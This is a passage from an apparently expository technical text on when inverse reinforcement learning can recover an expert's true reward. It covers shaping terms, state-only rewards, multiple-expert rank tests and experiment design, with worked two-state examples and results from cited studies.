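The discount factor matters because it appears in the shaping term. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expert who likes B goes there with probability 0.711, but an agent who gets 0.5 for arriving still does so with probability 0.622. With larger shaping terms, smaller changes in the discount factor can cause large differences in behaviour. An agent who gets 500 for arriving in B and −999 for each step spent there behaves exactly like the expert at a discount factor of 0.5, since 500 − 0.5 × 999 = 0.5. At 0.51 the same sum is −9.49, and the agent almost never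 goes to B. Skalse and Abate prove that any change of discount factor can produce such a difference, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) propose avoiding the problem by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. Suppose the true reward has this form, and the observer finds another state-only reward that gives the same policy. The two must differ by a shaping term, γE[f(s′)] − f(s). Both rewards depend only on the state, so their difference cannot depend on the action, and E[f(s′)] must be the same for every action. If each action leads to a single state with certainty, f must have the same value in all the states reachable from s in one step.

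Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, f is constant and the observer has found the true reward up to a constant. In the example, A can lead to A or B, so A and B are linked.

Cao and colleagues point out that linking is not always enough when transitions are random. If there is only one action, chance may lead from every state to every other, but the expert makes no choices that could reveal anything about the reward. Consider the functions of the state whose expected next value, in each state, is the same for every action. The exact condition is that all such functions are constant. This reduces to linking if transitions are deterministic, or if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

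Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which works under all transition probabilities must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because the reward for arriving in B works under all transition probabilities but depends on the next state. The converse does hold for rewards that depend on the state and action. When all actions have the same effect, as with the blocked door, an expert with a state-only reward is indifferent between them, so a table that gives a higher reward to one action wrongly predicts a preference.

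Adversarial IRL splits the classifier's score into a reward g and a potential h. If g depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic and all states are linked, perfect training recovers the true reward as g and the expert's value function as h, each up to a constant. On random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and planning with it remained optimal after the transition probabilities changed. When g could also depend on the action, the method learned a shaped reward, and planning with it after the change did only slightly better than random choice.

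Two larger tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the opening had moved from one side to the other. Only the state-only version of adversarial IRL produced a policy that reached the goal consistently, while policies from the other methods tried to repeat the old route. In the second, a four-legged "ant" lost the use of its two front legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and one copied from the healthy ant scored −59.

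Restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state lowers performance when the environment does not change. On HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. A likely reason is that the robot's true reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

Behaviour can sometimes show that a state-only reward is wrong. Cao and colleagues give a set of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward fits the behaviour. An agent who likes switching states fails this test, because it prefers B when in A and A when in B. But the agent who enjoys choosing "go to B" passes, so the observer would infer that it likes B and wrongly expect it to stop choosing "go to B" when the door is blocked.

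### What a second environment adds

An observer who can watch the expert after the door is blocked doesn't need to assume a state-only reward. The rewards that explain the original behaviour are (0.5a, a − 0.5b, 1 − 0.5a + b, 1 + 0.5b). With the door blocked, the expert is indifferent in A, so the first two entries must be equal. This means a = b, and the reward is the true one plus a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. The observer writes the formula for the feasible rewards once for each environment, with the same reward on the left and a different unknown value function on the right. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

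(E − γ₁P₁)v₁ − (E − γ₂P₂)v₂ = λ(log π₂ − log π₁).

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. A constant always remains free, and if nothing else does, the reward is identifiable up to that constant. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors, or both.

The equations may also have no solution. Every randomising policy can be explained by some reward, but two policies usually have no common explanation unless the experts share a reward and respond to it as the model assumes. A missing solution is therefore evidence against these assumptions. If the expert were indifferent in A after the door was blocked but stayed in B with probability 0.622 instead of 0.670, no single reward would explain the behaviour in both environments.

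Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant. In the example, the log-odds of going to B are originally 0.5w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on being in B and w₂ the weight on choosing "go to B". A second environment changes the coefficient of w₁. The table assumes that the observer already knows the original behaviour exactly. The last column gives roughly how many choices in A the observer needs to tell the expert who likes B from the agent who enjoys the walk, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power:

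| Second environment | Log-odds of "go to B" in A | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| The two actions swap effects | −0.5w₁ + w₂ | 30 |
| The door from A to B is blocked | w₂ | 130 |
| The discount factor is 0.9 | 0.9w₁ + w₂ | 230 |
| Actions succeed 90 per cent of the time | 0.4w₁ + w₂ | 3,300 |

All four identify the reward in theory, but the last needs about a hundred times as much data as the first.

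### A rank test for several experts

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data. Two randomising experts with the same reward identify it up to a constant if and only if

rank[E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2n − 1.

This condition has the same form as the rank condition for features, with the second environment's shaping terms in place of the features. The two sets of shaping terms must share only the constants. With the blocked door, the rank is 3, as required. For three experts, a larger matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

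If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to the exact condition for identifying a state-only reward from one expert. Observing an expert with a second discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, but it does not help in environments where that assumption would also fail to identify the reward. For example, on the chessboard grid where every move changes the colour of the agent's square, behaviour does not reveal a bonus for white squares at any discount factor.

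The observer often has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can raise the rank of the matrix. Someone who estimated the same environment twice would get two slightly different matrices and might wrongly conclude that the reward was identifiable. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the estimation error for each action.

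The test succeeded on all 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions. It also succeeded on a 100-cell grid, both when the experts faced different amounts of random movement and when they had different discount factors.

No number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully if part of the state is exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect it. Someone who enjoys sunny weather can't make the sun shine, so this preference never affects their choices. Leaving the preference unknown does no harm unless the new environment lets them act on it, for example by moving to a sunnier place.

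### Enough data for one new environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a recovered reward is guaranteed to work under all new transition probabilities and constraints only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. But a planner usually has a particular environment in mind. For that case, Rolland and colleagues show that two experts are enough if and only if observing a third expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. The planner can check this with another rank test, without a third expert.

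Rolland and colleagues tested learning from multiple experts on a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step. The wind direction is exogenous, so the reward is not identifiable. With four experts, each acting under a different wind distribution, the recovered reward gave the right policy under new distributions, and adding more experts did not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

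Their other example is a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Data from two firms facing different volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. This left 247 independent changes to the reward, besides adding a constant, that the firms' behaviour could not reveal. The transfer test still succeeded for a third, much higher volatility.

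Rolland and colleagues identified the firm's reward completely by assuming that it combines three features, namely output, remaining capital and investment. With two experts and d features, identification requires a matrix of rank 2n + d, and the matrix here had exactly the required rank of 803. The method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

### What no behaviour can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between ambiguity that more experiments can remove and ambiguity that they cannot. They study exactly optimal experts whose reward depends only on the state. No environment can reveal the scale of such a reward or a constant added to it, and they treat both as a choice of units.

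The zero reward is also consistent with the expert's behaviour in every experiment, so Amin and Singh require a method to find the right reward only when the expert has some preference.

A researcher who can add a known reward can fix the scale of the unknown one. Suppose a penalty of 1 for each step in B makes an optimal expert indifferent between A and B. Then, without the penalty, B is worth 1 more to the expert than A, in the same units as the penalty. A penalty also reveals an unknown temperature. It lowers the randomising two-state expert's log-odds of choosing B by 0.5 if the temperature is 1, and by 0.25 if both the reward and the temperature are twice as large.

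However, a toll does not remove the ambiguity due to shaping. The expert who likes B and the agent who enjoys the walk both become indifferent at a toll of 1. To tell them apart, the observer has to change where the actions lead or how heavily future rewards are discounted.

### Experiments that the observer designs

Amin and Singh's method needs very few environments if the researcher can build any environment. The expert first chooses between pairs of states by staying in one or moving to the other. One environment can contain many pairs, so with n states, a knockout tournament finds the best state after about log₂ n environments, and another finds the worst. In each remaining state, the expert then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds by bisection shows where the state's reward lies between theirs. For 1,000 states and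 an accuracy of 1 per cent of the full range, the whole procedure takes about 26 environments.

Few researchers can send an expert to any state they choose, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of possible environments. They greedily pick the environment that is guaranteed to remove the largest volume of candidate rewards, observe the expert there, and repeat. If the best strategy achieves a given reduction in volume with m environments, the greedy one comes within ε of that reduction with m ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume.

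They tested this on a 10 by 10 grid, adding walls to make different mazes. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. For comparison, they applied Ng and Russell's margin rule to single mazes, trying 100 mazes and ten values of the penalty λ. Even the best combination, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward, had an error above 5 in the worst cell. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

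The greedy method also ended by using a version of the margin rule to pick one of the remaining rewards. A selection rule matters less when it has fewer rewards to choose from, and the results were similar for different values of λ until λ approached 1, when the rule began to return zero.

### Learning from a series of tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that performs a series of tasks for a person. The person's reward in each task is the sum of an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as the wish to drive considerately, and a known part specific to the task, such as parking. Because the known part fixes the scale, the unknown part can be recovered up to an additive constant.

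If the agent chooses the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on the number of states. It uses an environment where the person can either stay in their current state or move to a reference state, and it adjusts the known rewards in all states simultaneously by bisection. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine them all to within 0.01.

The agent usually has to take tasks as they come. In this version it proposes a policy, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and plans with the one at its centre. When it makes a mistake, the demonstration shows which side of a plane through the centre contains the true reward. The agent discards the other side and draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown weights between −1 and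 1, it makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however awkward the sequence of tasks. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can avoid a number that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε).

This bound limits mistakes but does not guarantee that the agent identifies the reward. If every task is the same, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration without ever learning the person's reward.

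When the person can show only single trajectories, the bound grows roughly as d²/ε². The person also has to start each demonstration from the state where the agent went wrong, because a demonstration started afresh might never reach that state.

### Demonstrations or a selection rule

A selection rule requires almost no extra work, and it carries no risk for a randomising expert in an unchanged environment. In a new environment, it is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Skalse and Abate describe when such an assumption is enough. Suppose the true reward belongs to some class, such as sparse rewards, with probability 95 per cent, and the method always picks from that class. If all the rewards in the class that explain the behaviour are equivalent, the chosen reward is right with probability at least 95 per cent. The rank-based rule of Shehab and colleagues transferred well in a test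 where its assumption was true. In the two-state example, though, six rewards tie for sparsest and are not all equivalent, so knowing that the true reward is sparse would not be enough.

New demonstrations replace that assumption with two others, that the expert has the same reward in both environments and that it has already adapted to the new one. A person who has used a door for years may still push it out of habit the week after someone locks it, and an observer would mistake the habit for a liking for pushing the door. Waiting until the behaviour settles reduces this risk, but the demonstrations then take longer to collect.

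It therefore makes sense to run the transfer test before collecting new data. If the existing experts are enough for the planned environment, more demonstrations would only improve the estimates. If they are not, the observer would learn more about the expert's motive from about 130 choices at the blocked door than from a million in the original environment. When nobody can arrange such an experiment, past changes in the environment may serve instead. Rolland and colleagues note that economic conditions change constantly, so a single decision-maker observed over time can take the place of several experts.
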